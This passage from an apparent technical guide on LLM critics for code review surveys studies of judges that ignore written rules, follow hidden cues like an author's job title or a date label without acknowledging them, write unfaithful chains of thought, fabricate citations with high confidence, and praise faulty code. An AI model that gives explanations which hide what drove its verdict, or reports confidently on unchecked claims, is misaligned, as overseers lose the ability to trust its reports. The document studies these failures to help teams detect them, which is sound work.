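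Gur-Arieh and colleagues use "ambiguity collapse" to describe what happens when a model is given a term with several legitimate readings and settles on one, bypassing the discussion by which people would normally decide. They mention an Iowa school district that used ChatGPT in 2023, instead of reviewing each book by hand, to screen its library catalogue for books that a state law prohibited because they depicted "sex acts". People often settle ambiguous terms too, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that models differ because they do it at scale, users often take the answer as final, and there is usually no identifiable author or route of appeal. Their paper is conceptual and does not measure how often this happens. They accept that a model often has to choose one reading to be useful.

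Replacing a critic's underlying model can change a team's policy even if nobody edits the rubric. Different models apply incompatible definitions of "hate speech" in moderation decisions, according to work that Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite. A team that upgrades its critic should therefore rerun borderline cases as well as clear ones.

### TradeoffBench and the banned majority vote

Pan and colleagues built the TradeoffBench benchmark to test whether models obey a clear and complete rule. It contains 4,200 pairs of responses to small generated tasks, such as adding numbers or converting units. Each response passes or fails five criteria: correctness, completeness, format, brevity and the use of a required word. A program confirms every result. In one pair, the task is to say whether 66 or 11 is larger, and both responses answer 66. Response A includes the two supporting facts that the rubric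 requires, but pads the answer past the word limit. Response B is short but omits one of the facts.

In the main test, the models received only a list of five entries, one per criterion, and not the responses themselves. Each entry was "A only", "B only" or "same". The prompt contained the whole decision rule. The answer is A if some entries favour A and none favours B, and B in the reverse case. It is "equal" if every entry is "same", and "underdetermined" if some entries favour A and others favour B. The prompt also included an instruction not to infer weights, priorities, severity or a majority rule.

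In 2,566 pairs, one response was better on some criteria and worse on none, and in 289 the two were equal. These pairs served as controls. In the remaining 1,345, the criteria conflicted, and the only permitted answer was "underdetermined". The researchers tested six open-weight models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, which answered without first reasoning in writing. They then repeated the test with A and B swapped to see whether each model would pick the same response.

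| Model | Conflicts where it picked a forbidden winner | Conflicts where it picked the same winner in both orders |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 8.9% | 0 |
| EXAONE-4.0-32B | 10.4% | 102 |
| OLMo-Hybrid-7B | 17.6% | 62 |
| Phi-4-14B | 22.4% | 165 |
| Qwen3-8B | 25.7% | 72 |
| GLM-4-9B | 81.1% | 176 |

All six models answered every control correctly in both orders, so they could read the list and apply the rest of the rule. The last column adds up to 577 picks that did not depend on the order. In all of them, the model picked the response that won more criteria, even though the prompt had explicitly banned deciding by majority vote. Where the criteria were evenly split, no model picked the same response in both orders.

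The 577 picks are only part of the misbehaviour. The models made 2,233 forbidden picks in the original order alone, but did not repeat most of them when the order was swapped. In 766 conflicts, GLM-4-9B chose the first response in both orders. Mistral-Small-24B also favoured the majority, but only when the majority's response came first. So at least two habits competed with the written rule: counting criteria and preferring the first response. The lists contained no subject matter, so the models' opinions about content cannot explain either habit. Pan and colleagues make no claim about what happened inside the models.

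A version of the test with the full response texts shows that the rule did have an effect. When the prompt only asked which response was better overall and allowed a tie, the six models picked a winner in 97 to 100% of 849 conflicts. With the decision rule in the prompt, five of them did so in only 36 to 71%, while GLM-4-9B stayed at 99%. But accuracy also fell, from 95–99% to 52–75%, on pairs with a clear winner, where the rule should have changed nothing. A team that adds a rule to stop one kind of wrong verdict should therefore check that verdicts on other cases haven't become worse.

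### What reasoning changes

Models that reason before answering did far better. Pan and colleagues tested all 243 combinations of the five entries, of which 180 are conflicts. They presented each combination in both orders and three formats, and ran each version three times on each of three models: Qwen3-8B, EXAONE-4.0-32B and the newer Qwen3.8-27B. The models broke the rule in 2 of 9,720 judgements on conflicts with reasoning switched on, and in 2,075 with it switched off. With reasoning on, they also got all 3,402 controls right, so they were not answering "underdetermined" every time.

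In one of the two remaining errors, Qwen3-8B missed an entry that favoured B. In the other, EXAONE-4.0-32B wrote in its reasoning that the criteria conflicted four to one, but still gave the majority's answer. So a model can state the fact that triggers a rule and still not follow the rule, though this hardly ever happened on these inputs.

This is good evidence for the view that stronger models will follow written rules well enough to decide for themselves. It also suggests that TradeoffBench's headline figures of 9 to 81% are a poor guide to current reasoning models, since they come from small models answering without reasoning first. The figures still matter for teams that turn reasoning off to save time or money, because the reasoning models wrote up to 1,511 tokens per answer instead of at most 17.

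With reasoning off, the format of the facts greatly affected how often Qwen3-8B broke the rule, even though the rule and the facts stayed the same. It broke the rule in 79% of conflicts when the entries were words, 28% when they were the numbers −1, 0 and 1, and 8% when they were in a table with a row for each criterion. If a team has to use a fast model, putting the facts in a table seems worth trying before rewriting the rule.

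### From clean lists to real text

A critic usually has to judge each criterion from the output itself before it can apply the rule. To test both steps together, Pan and colleagues gave reasoning models the response texts and the explicit rule for 200 TradeoffBench conflicts, each in both orders. Qwen3-8B picked a winner the rule forbade in 84 of 400 judgements and Qwen3.8-27B in 31. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol never did, and it answered all the controls correctly.

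The researchers then removed the decision rule and asked GPT-6.1 Sol to judge each criterion and give an overall assessment, with "underdetermined" still allowed as an answer. The model identified a conflict in all 400 cases but picked a winner in 176, and in 119 of those it did not state the trade-off. When one response had won more criteria, the model never picked the other. It picked a winner in 23 of 24 cases where the criteria split four to one, but in only 8 of 148 where they split one to one. So this much stronger model still tends to count criteria, as the small ones do, unless a rule forbids it.

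The tasks in TradeoffBench are artificial, and a program can check every criterion. A more realistic test used MultiPref, a collection of chatbot responses that people compared in pairs. Four people judged each pair on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. In 23 pairs, all four agreed that one response was better on some criteria and worse on others. Under the explicit rule, the right answer for these pairs is "underdetermined". Four reasoning models read the conversations and applied the rule to each pair in both orders.

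| Model | Picked a winner | Usable answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 16 | 45 |
| Qwen3-8B | 25 | 46 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 35 | 46 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 25 | 29 |

None of these answers broke the rule according to the model's own scores. Each time a model picked a winner, it had scored that response ahead on at least one criterion and behind on none. The models disagreed with the human raters about the facts the rule depends on. When GPT-6.1 Sol received the human raters' scores for each criterion instead of judging the criteria itself, it answered "underdetermined" in all 46 presentations.

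A model could also produce such consistency by first preferring one response overall and then scoring the criteria to match. The rule does not seem to have caused this, because GPT-6.1 Sol reported about as many conflicts without the rule (37) as with it (38), across 73 pairs that included controls. But this comparison can't rule out a general preference that influences all the scores under both prompts.

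A program that applied the same rule to the models' criterion scores would have returned the same verdicts on these pairs, because the models had already applied the rule correctly to their own scores. Moving the rule into code removes mistakes in applying it, which are common in models that answer immediately, but it does not correct wrong scores.

It is also not always clear whose scores are wrong. Pan and colleagues applied the rule to each MultiPref rater's own scores and compared the result with that rater's overall preference. The two were opposite in 0.6% of 2,707 comparisons. The figure rose to 28.8% when they used the average scores of the other three raters instead. So raters often disagree about single criteria as well as whole outputs. The 23 conflict pairs largely avoid this problem, because all four raters agreed on the direction of each criterion.

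### How much of a verdict the criteria explain

Teams don't have to build a benchmark to look for outside influences on their critic's verdicts. If the critic scores each criterion and also gives an overall score, they can check how well the first predict the second. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, call this *schematic adherence*. For each output *i*, the critic gives scores $f_{i1}, \dots, f_{ik}$ on *k* criteria and an overall score $o_i$. A regression finds the weights that best reproduce the overall scores:

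$$o_i = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{k} \beta_j f_{ij} + \varepsilon_i.$$

Schematic adherence is the R² of this regression, the share of the variation in overall scores that the criterion scores account for. The full method also fits a version with squares and products of the criterion scores, and keeps the higher R². A value of 1 means the criterion scores determine the overall score, and 0 means they don't help predict it.

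A hypothetical critic marks each code change as correct or incorrect and as clear or unclear, then gives it an overall score out of ten. It reviews eight changes, one short and one long for each of the four combinations of marks.

| Correct | Clear | Overall score, short change | Overall score, long change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 1 | 3 |
| No | Yes | 2 | 4 |
| Yes | No | 3 | 5 |
| Yes | Yes | 4 | 6 |

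The best-fitting formula is 2 points, plus 2 if the code is correct, plus 1 if it is clear. The overall scores have a mean of 3.5, and their squared distances from the mean add up to 18. The formula accounts for 10 of those 18, so R² is 10/18, or 0.56. The remaining 0.44 comes from score differences between changes with identical marks. Here the long change always gets two points more, although length is not in the rubric. Real data would not list the cause in its own column, but a low R² would be a reason to look for a cause.

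*Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar, 2026) reports that schematic adherence in the original study ranged from 0.10 for DeepSeek-R1-32B to 0.74 for GPT-4o-mini. At the low end, the judge's own criterion scores did not explain 90% of the variation in its overall scores. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the range is not a reliable estimate for current critics. But DeepSeek-R1-32B does reason before it answers, so reasoning does not guarantee that an overall score will follow from the criteria.

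A critic can have high schematic adherence without following the rubric. A critic that ignores correctness and bases its overall score only on clarity would have a schematic adherence of 1, even if the rubric made correctness the most important criterion. A critic that decides on the overall score first and copies it into every criterion would also have a schematic adherence of 1. The regression weights can reveal the first problem, because the weight for correctness would be zero, but they can't reveal the second. A low value may also come from random variation between runs.

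Small samples inflate R². With five criteria, the version with squares and products has 20 terms to fit. Fitting it to 30 outputs with random scores would give an R² of about 0.69 on average, compared with about 0.04 for 500 outputs.

### Rules that get lost among others

Long rubrics cause two problems that are easy to confuse. The first is multiplication, where mistakes add up over many rules even if the critic applies each one as well as it would alone, as with the false alarms in the earlier ten-rule example. The second is overload, where the critic applies each rule less well as the team adds others. Splitting a rubric into several calls helps with overload but not with multiplication, since the critic still has to get every rule right.

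Testing a rule both alone and alongside other rules shows whether the other rules affect how well a critic applies it. The tests on RuVerBench come close to this comparison. Combining rubric items in one call lowered accuracy on long coding records but did not consistently lower it on shorter research reports, so a limit such as "no more than ten rules" would not suit every critic.

The position and wording of a rule may matter too. Wahi describes a prompt that told an agent to use tools, which caused loops in a test environment that had none. A polite instruction at the end of the prompt not to call tools there failed to override the earlier command. The loops stopped once the instruction was at the top of the relevant section and said that it took priority. Wahi concludes that position helps determine which instruction the model follows. But the position and wording changed together, so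 either could have stopped the loops, and the model was an agent, not a critic. Removing the contradiction is safer. A rubric with a general rule in one place and its exception forty lines later risks the same problem, and the exception can usually be written into the rule.

### What rewriting the rubric achieves

When a judge ignored its rules, Wahi reworded them more forcefully over six rounds. The judge scored the quality of code in 54 directories from 1 to 5. The table shows how often its score exactly matched the reference score, and the average distance between the two.

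| Round | Change to the judge's prompt | Exact matches out of 54 | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 25 (46.3%) | 0.67 |
| 2 | Tighter definitions, to reduce leniency | 24 (44.4%) | 0.69 |
| 3 | Caps on the score for backend memory leaks | 25 (46.3%) | 0.69 |
| 4 | Steps for the judge to verify its reasoning | 24 (44.4%) | 0.65 |
| 5 | Caps on the score for subscriptions left open in user interfaces | 23 (42.6%) | 0.72 |
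| 6 | Rationale before the score, with the rubric unchanged | 28 (51.9%) | 0.57 |

Four rounds of rewriting the rubric brought no improvement. In the sixth round, Wahi kept the rubric's wording and changed only the output format, requiring the judge to write its rationale before its score. A language model produces its answer piece by piece, and each piece can depend only on what comes before it, so a rationale written after the score cannot influence the score. Wahi concludes that rubric text is generally advice, which a model may weigh lightly or ignore, but that a model has to follow the output order.

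The argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Round 6 exactly matched the reference scores on five more directories than round 5, and on only three more than the original rubric. Even if the new format had corrected five scores without making any others wrong, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time. Wahi ran each version once. Senior engineers had scored only 15 of the 54 directories, and a model tuned to their scores had labelled the other 39, so most of the table measures agreement with another model. The report also has a single author. Average error did fall from 0.72 to 0.57, which is consistent with the rise in exact matches.

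Requiring a rationale before the score does not ensure that the score follows from the rationale. In its error on TradeoffBench, EXAONE described the conflict first and still gave the forbidden answer. A model that already reasons before it answers will probably gain less from this format.

Other work shows that the wording of a prompt can matter a great deal. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, tested ten reasoning models under several designs. In one task, the judge classified 600 question-and-answer pairs as accurate or not. Detailed prompts reduced the judges' leniency by 28.9 percentage points, yet design choices rarely affected their accuracy. This can be reconciled with Wahi's result, because a stricter prompt can make a judge reject more answers, both bad and good, while the total number of errors hardly changes. For a gate, that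 means fewer escapes and more false blocks, which may or may not be a good tradeoff. Switching to another model changed leniency by up to 56.1 points, about twice as much as the detailed prompts did.

Making a judge write more before it decides does not always help either. In one test in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), the judge had to restate the material before checking summaries for unsupported claims. The restatements were mostly faithful, but accuracy fell from 70.0% to 66.5% and the judge raised more false alarms. Restating the material does not require the judge to connect a fault to a criterion, as writing a rationale does, so a team should test the particular writing step it plans to add.

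## Why a critic's stated reasons are not evidence

Requiring a critic to write its rationale before its score may improve the score, but the rationale can still leave out what produced the score. Suppose the team in the invoice example suspects that its critic is harder on junior developers. The team submits the same code change twice, changing only the description, which says that an intern wrote the code the first time and a senior engineer the second. The critic blocks the first submission, saying the error handling around the upload is too thin. It passes the second, calling the same error handling adequate for a nightly job, and neither review mentions who wrote the code.

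Either review would look reasonable on its own. But the code is identical, so the error handling cannot explain the different verdicts. If this happens across many changes, and much more often than when the team submits identical text twice, then the author's job title is affecting the verdicts. The team can therefore measure rationalisation as the gap between what changes a critic's verdict and what its explanation mentions, without knowing how the model works inside.

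### Verdict shift and cue acknowledgment

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) measured this gap in six LLM judges. Each judge read a question with two answers, picked the better one and gave a brief reason. Below the answers, the researchers added an invented label for each, which they call a *cue*, such as a sentence dating the answer to 2025 or 1950. They then swapped the cues without changing the answers or their order.

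The *verdict shift rate* is the proportion of pairs whose verdict changes when the labels are swapped. The *cue acknowledgment rate* is the proportion of explanations that explicitly mention the cue. A judge with a high shift rate and a low acknowledgment rate is rationalising.

The published shift figures differ a little from this definition. Out of *n* pairs, let $n_+$ be the number in which the judge picks whichever answer has the "2025" label, and $n_-$ the number in which it picks whichever has the "1950" label. Then

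$$\text{shift as defined} = \frac{n_+ + n_-}{n}, \qquad \text{shift as published} = \frac{n_+ - n_-}{n}.$$

A published shift of 30% on 100 pairs could mean that 30 verdicts followed the newer date, or that 35 followed it and 5 went the other way. So the published figure is a lower bound on how many verdicts changed. Its advantage is that random changes tend to cancel out, since they should go both ways about equally often.

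The researchers used 100 pairs from ELI5, a collection of plain-language answers to factual questions, and 100 from LitBench, a collection of short creative texts. The table shows the date-label results for five of the judges.

| Judge | ELI5: shift | ELI5: acknowledged | LitBench: shift | LitBench: acknowledged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30% | 0% | 16% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13% | 0% | 9% | 1% |
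| Llama 3 70B | 37% | 0% | 14% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37% | 46% | 31% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 32% | 57% | 29% | 5% |

On ELI5, date labels changed at least 30 of GPT-4o's 100 verdicts, but none of its explanations mentioned the labels, so reading them would not have revealed the bias. The largest shift from date labels was 71%, for Claude 3 Haiku on LitBench, and its explanations didn't mention the labels either.

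On ELI5, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 often mentioned the date in their stated reasons, but their verdicts shifted about as much as those of GPT-4o and Llama 3. Mentioning a cue evidently doesn't stop a judge from following it. On LitBench, the same two models almost never mentioned the date, so a critic that mentions a cue when judging one kind of output may not do so when judging another.

A judge should say when an answer's date affected its verdict, even if the date was a fair thing to consider. It may be fair for factual answers, since an explanation from 1950 may be out of date, but it is harder to justify for creative writing.

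The gender labels give a rough idea of how much of this could be noise. They shifted verdicts by between −6% and +4%, with no consistent direction, and no judge mentioned them. Most of the shifts from date labels are far outside that range, but some of the paper's other results are within it. On ELI5, for example, GPT-4o preferred answers labelled as human over answers labelled as machine-written by 6%, which is weak evidence of a preference because the biggest gender shift was just as large.

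Besides omitting labels that affected the verdicts, explanations sometimes mentioned labels that had no clear effect. When the labels gave the authors' ethnicity, Qwen3 mentioned them in 46% of its ELI5 explanations and Gemma 3 in 25%, although the models' net shifts were only −3% and 0%.

These models date from 2024 and 2025, so their rates are not estimates for the critics a team would use in late 2026. The prompt also asked for the verdict before the reason, and a brief reason leaves a lot out anyway. The method applies to newer critics better than the rates do. A team can submit each output to its own critic with two different labels and count the verdicts that change. It should check whether the critic acknowledges the label only where the verdict changed, because the overall rate also includes cases where the label made no difference.

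### When a rubric supplies the excuse

A natural remedy is to make the judge work through the rubric's criteria before it decides. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) tested this on five small judges of 7 to 9 billion parameters. In most of the experiments, the judges compared two paraphrases of the same summary, so neither deserved to win. The researchers first labelled one as written by an LLM and the other as written by an older summarising program. After the judge gave its verdict, they swapped the labels, presented the new ones as correct, and let the judge revise its verdict.

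Under a plain prompt, the judges changed 76 to 85% of their verdicts after the reveal. When prompted to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, they still changed 76 to 82%. They changed 5 to 22% when they had to write notes with quoted passages first, then score from those notes without editing them.

Part of that fall probably comes from ties. With no labels shown, judges using locked notes called the pair a tie in 82 to 94% of cases, while judges using the plain prompt almost never did. A tie was the right answer here, but the result is weak evidence about how judges handle pairs in which one text is better. The study also reports no confidence intervals.

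Working through the criteria made one bias, the preference for longer text, worse. When the researchers padded one summary with redundant text, verdicts moved towards it by 4 to 11 percentage points under the plain prompt, 9 to 14 under the criteria prompt and at most 2 with locked notes. The explanations under the criteria prompt also echoed the cue most often. A plausible reason is that a criterion such as completeness gives a judge an acceptable way to describe a preference for length. If so, a detailed rubric can make a rationalisation harder to recognise, because the judge is citing a reason the team approved.

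### Reasoning before the answer

Many current models work towards an answer in writing before giving it. This text, called a *chain of thought*, can influence the answer, unlike a reason written after the verdict. Researchers call a chain of thought *faithful* if it records what shaped the answer.

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) showed that models may rely on a hidden cue, leave it out of the chain of thought and produce a justification afterwards, according to Tapwal and colleagues. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) extended the work to reasoning models and found that they seldom revealed hints that had clearly influenced their answers. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin et al., 2025) also found after-the-fact explanations, according to Marioriyad and colleagues.

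Newer models still show the problem. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues...* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6, on answering questions rather than judging. The questions covered contested matters, such as a county vote on resettling refugees, and the prompts included a cue about which side the user favoured.

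The study separates mentioning the user's preference from recording a decision to act on it. A chain of thought may note once that the user is conservative and then argue for the conservative side throughout, without ever connecting the two. If *c* is the share of answers that follow the cue, and *r* the share of those answers whose chain of thought records the decision, then the share that follow it silently is

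$$c(1-r).$$

If, hypothetically, *c* = 0.5 and *r* = 0.4, 30% of all answers would follow the cue with no record of the decision to do so. By this standard, even the explanations in which Qwen3 named a date label may not have been candid, because Qwen3 could name the label without admitting that it influenced its answer.

All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the cue appeared in a tool result, such as a retrieved email, than when the same text appeared in the user's message. The difference ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1 32B. The models also recorded the decision less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material than when a summary stated it. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably eliminate the difference between tool results and user messages.

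If critics behave the same way, this matters for code review, because a critic working in a repository gets much of its material through tools. An author's name in a commit message or an earlier reviewer's opinion in a comment thread is the kind of cue that models in the study were least likely to acknowledge.

The measurements have two weaknesses. First, some answers might have matched the user's preference even without the cue, although the researchers reduced this problem by keeping only cases in which the model had not committed itself when the cue was absent. Second, a language model labeled the chains of thought. Labels from a second model gave the same main findings but more recorded decisions for every model tested.

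A summary of a chain of thought can look more candid than the reasoning it summarises. *Value Leakage* (2026) examines a task in which Claude Opus 4.8's values biased its answers. A classifier labelled the raw reasoning as denying bias in almost every case, and never as admitting it. Some summaries of that reasoning did count as admissions, apparently because a summary can join two statements that are unconnected in the raw text.

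The evidence is mixed on whether longer reasoning reduces the bias itself, even if the text doesn't record it. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) covers seven models from four families and compares reasoning models with similar models that don't reason on judgement calls, such as estimates and trade-offs. The reasoning model wasn't less biased in any family, and no model became reliably less biased as it reasoned for longer. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), an option's position influenced four small models more strongly when they had to explain before choosing.

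But *DERELAB* (2026) reports a large benefit from longer reasoning. On one type of logic problem, Qwen3-32B revised its conclusions correctly far more often when new information agreed with them than when it conflicted, a gap of about 67 percentage points. The gap nearly disappeared in the variant that reasons at length. Reasoning may help most when there is a definite answer to work out, which would also fit its large effect on TradeoffBench. Checking whether a loop can run past the end of a list is that kind of problem, while deciding whether error handling is "adequate" is closer to a judgement call.

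### A fault that the judge praised

Explanations can also go wrong about something that the critic has evidently found. In Wahi's library example, the judge described code that discards every error as defensive. In the invoice job, the equivalent would be:

```python
try:
    upload(invoice)
except Exception:
    pass
```

If the upload fails, the program carries on without recording the failure, so nobody would learn that the invoice never arrived. "Defensive" is an understandable description of code like this, because it does prevent a crash.

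Wahi calls this misvaluation rather than inattention, but another of Wahi's cases looks more like inattention. A backend service reserved memory in a busy loop and never released it, so it would eventually crash under load. The judge gave it 4 out of 5 for robustness and praised its conventional naming, while a human expert gave it 1. The praise that Wahi reports does not mention memory.

A critic that misses a problem needs a different fix from one that finds the problem but misjudges it. A critic that overlooked the memory leak might find it if given a shorter input, a direct question about memory or a tool that measures memory use. A critic that found the discarded errors but counted them as a strength needs to be given the missing standard, for instance a rule that code must not discard an error without recording it.

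Wahi's diagnosis has a weakness of its own, because it takes the judge's explanation at face value. Perhaps something else, such as tidy naming, produced the high score, and the remark about defensive code merely fitted it. The team could find out by changing the code so that it logs every error and reports the failure, then scoring both versions several times:

- If the score falls, the judge was giving credit for discarding errors.
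- If it rises, the judge had counted the discarded errors as a fault, but other qualities outweighed it.
- If it stays the same, the error handling probably had no effect on the score, and the remark doesn't explain it.

### Whether explaining improves the verdict

A critic might judge better when it explains itself, even if the explanation is unfaithful. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 13 judges and a set of 650 questions called SAGE. Each question had six answers, and the judges compared all 15 pairs in both orders. A comparison was inconsistent if the judge's preference changed when the answers were swapped. The easy version of SAGE used answers from six models of very different ability, while the hard version used answers from a single model, which were much closer in quality.

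The judges normally explained their verdict before giving it. In the comparison, the researchers told them to give only the verdict. The table shows the share of inconsistent pairs for five judges.

| Judge | Easy, with explanation | Easy, verdict only | Hard, with explanation | Hard, verdict only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 8.2% | 25.0% | 24.4% |
| GPT-5 Chat | 14.3% | 15.2% | 43.6% | 44.7% |
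| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 15.7% | 12.9% | 46.7% | 34.9% |
| Qwen3-30B | 16.2% | 18.0% | 41.3% | 64.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% | 36.4% | 57.3% | 62.5% |

Without explanations, 10 of the 13 judges became less consistent on easy cases, but only 7 did on hard ones. Several of these changes were tiny. Explaining therefore seems to improve consistency modestly when one answer is clearly better, while its effect on close calls depends on the judge.

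Feng and colleagues suggest that weaker models need to explain their verdicts and that the strongest don't. Their data fit this only loosely. GPT-4o mini was among the least consistent judges on hard cases, yet it improved from 50.2% to 41.7% (lower is better) when it stopped explaining. For models that reason before every answer, such as DeepSeek-R1, the test probably removed only the visible explanation, not the reasoning.

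In another of their experiments, inconsistency fell by 16.1% when a judge wrote its criteria once per question and then used them for every pair of answers. The researchers infer that judges otherwise change their criteria to suit the answers they are comparing. A judge that does so can justify nearly any preference, because some criterion will usually favour the answer it picked. Most of the inconsistency remained, though, which suggests that shifting criteria are only part of the problem.

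SAGE measures consistency, and a judge can be consistent for a bad reason. A judge that always picked the longer answer would give the same verdict whichever order the answers came in, and it could justify each verdict with a sensible paragraph about thoroughness. So the gains from explaining are a reason to let critics explain, but they aren't evidence that the explanations are true.

### What an explanation is good for

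A critic's reason for reporting a fault doesn't determine whether the fault exists. The critic in the invoice example might object to a change because an intern wrote it, but cite a plain-text password that really is on line 14. The team should still remove the password. An explanation is useful when it contains a claim about the output that a person or a program can check independently, such as "line 14 contains a password" or "a timeout here marks the invoice as sent". The explanation then identifies what to check, and the check provides the evidence.

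A critic's claim about its own verdict is harder to check. "I blocked this change because of the password" might be false even if the change contains a password. Testing the claim means removing the password and running the critic again several times. Developers reasonably expect that fixing the stated fault will clear the block. But if the real cause was the length of the change, removing the password won't clear the block, and the critic may give another reason.

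A critic's explanation is least useful as evidence when the verdict is a pass. "The error handling is sound and there are no security problems" gives a reader nothing specific to check, and a critic that had missed a password in the code could write the same sentence. A detailed explanation can make a pass more persuasive without making it any less likely that the critic missed a defect.

The complaint that error handling "may be insufficient" is weak evidence on its own, but a team can ask the critic for an input that would make an upload fail unnoticed. If the critic supplies one, a developer can run the code on it.

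## Requiring evidence and checking it

A gate can require every finding to contain a claim that someone can check by looking it up or running code. The critic fills in a record with fixed fields for each fault, and a program rejects any record with an empty field, which would rule out the vague complaint about error handling.

### A record for one finding

Take the upload code that discards errors, now with line numbers and a last line that marks the invoice as sent:

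```text
20  try:
21      upload(invoice)
22  except Exception:
23      pass
24  invoice.status = "sent"
```

The critic reports two faults. Both records look thorough, but only one of the faults exists.

| Field | Discarded error | Duplicate invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Rule identifier | ERR-2: never discard an error without recording it | PAY-1: never send an invoice twice |
| Exact quotation | `except Exception: pass` | `upload(invoice)` |
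| Location | `export.py`, lines 22–23 | `export.py`, line 21 |
| Claim | The job hides a failed upload and marks the invoice as sent | After a timeout, the job sends the same invoice again |
| How the fault would show | Make `upload` time out: no log entry appears and the status becomes "sent" | Make `upload` time out: the job calls it a second time for that invoice |
| Proposed severity | High | High |

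The identifier lets a program find the rule in the team's list. The quotation has to be an exact copy because a program can't reliably match a paraphrase to the file. It also needs a location because a line like `pass` may occur dozens of times. The claim should be a single sentence that could be false. The next field describes what someone would observe if the claim were true, and a critic with only a vague worry will struggle to fill it in. The team's list can override the severity that the critic proposes.

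Strategize Your Career's *AI Wrote More Code. Who Reviews It?* describes a similar record that one engineer requires from a set of AI reviewers. The record contains the location, the finding, why it matters, the evidence, the smallest useful correction and the reviewer's confidence. The evidence can include how the code behaved before the change, which helps distinguish a new fault from an old one nearby.

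A gate should ignore the confidence field unless the team has tested it. *HALLMARK* (2026) asked four Qwen3 models of different sizes, without search tools, whether references were real. The models called nearly every reference hallucinated, with a median stated confidence of 0.95 for each model. Their answers were almost unrelated to which references were fake.

### Four checks, roughly from cheap to expensive

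| Check | What a pass establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The quotation occurs at the stated location | The critic did not invent the text | Whether the text is a fault |
| The rule exists and covers this kind of output | The team has a rule that could apply | Whether the output breaks it |
| A test or statistical check reproduces the fault | The output behaves as the critic predicted under the tested conditions | Whether that behaviour is wrong, and how often the conditions arise |
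| A second model finds that the quotation supports the claim | Another model reads the evidence the same way | Whether both models misread it |

The order of the last two can reverse. An existing test may run in seconds, but writing a new one takes far more work than calling a model.

### Matching the quotation

Matching needs some tolerance, because a strict character-by-character comparison would reject the quotation about the discarded error, where the original has a line break and spaces between `Exception:` and `pass`. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can support answers to medical questions with quotations from clinical guidelines. Their matcher ignores differences in capital letters, spacing, dashes and quotation marks. It also accepts a quotation with an ellipsis if the fragments around the ellipsis occur in the source in the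 same order. It ignores fragments under ten characters and requires at least two that are ten characters or longer.

These tolerances need adjusting for other kinds of output. In code, capitals matter because `Invoice` and `invoice` can be different things. Ellipses can hide a decisive word. If a lease says "The tenant shall not sublet the flat", the quotation "The tenant shall … sublet the flat" passes the rule even though it reverses the meaning. In a safer design, the program uses the quotation only to find the passage, then copies the complete sentence for the later checks.

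How much this check catches depends on the model. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 31.0% of the quotations from Claude Haiku 4.5 failed it, compared with practically none from Claude Opus 5. The check is still worth running with a strong critic because it takes almost no resources, but it is unlikely to remove many bad findings.

Verified quotations can also help a judge who has no access to the source. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues had two models argue for opposing answers to a question about a story the judge could not read. A program marked a quotation as verified only if it matched the story exactly. Human judges answered 60% of questions correctly with no help and 88% after a debate, while model judges went from 48% to 76%. But the debates added arguments and an opponent as well as quotations, so this comparison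 can't show how much the verified quotations contributed.

### Looking up the rule

Peng and colleagues found that judges sometimes add demands that aren't in the rubric. A lookup stops a finding based on such a demand if the critic can't name a listed rule for it. The lookup can also check whether the rule covers the file. If the team's list excludes everything under `tests/` from the rule on hardcoded secrets, a program can read the path and set aside the finding about the dummy password. A scope such as "customer-facing code" works only if someone lists the directories it covers.

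Critics may also cite outside authorities, such as a research paper, a court decision or a protocol standard. Looking these up is less conclusive, because no public index covers everything, whereas the team's own list is complete and a rule that isn't on it doesn't exist. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) checked 40,840 citations written by language models against four academic indexes and a database of US court decisions. It classed 21.7% as real, 42.9% as fabricated and 35.4% as unverifiable. Gaps in an index cause errors in only one direction, by making real citations look fabricated. A lookup therefore needs a third result, *unresolved*, for cases where a missing entry doesn't show that the citation is fabricated. Other checks need it too, for instance when a test can't run because a service is down.

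Even a successful lookup doesn't show that the evidence is relevant. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), a study of legal citations, concludes that tools that only check whether a cited authority exists would miss real citations that don't support the point. The duplicate-invoice finding has the same weakness but would pass a lookup, because `upload(invoice)` is on line 21 and PAY-1 is a rule.

### Reproducing the fault

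The team tests both findings by replacing `upload` with a version that always times out and running the job on one invoice. No log entry appears and the status becomes "sent", as predicted in the first record. The job calls `upload` only once because the code never retries, so the prediction in the second record is wrong.

Running the test on the previous version of the code as well shows whether the change introduced the fault. The behaviour the test expects should come from the rule or the specification. A critic that can't point to either has only shown that the code differs from what the critic expected. For example, if the critic's test expects the status "failed" but the team's convention is "pending", the test will fail on code that handles the timeout properly.

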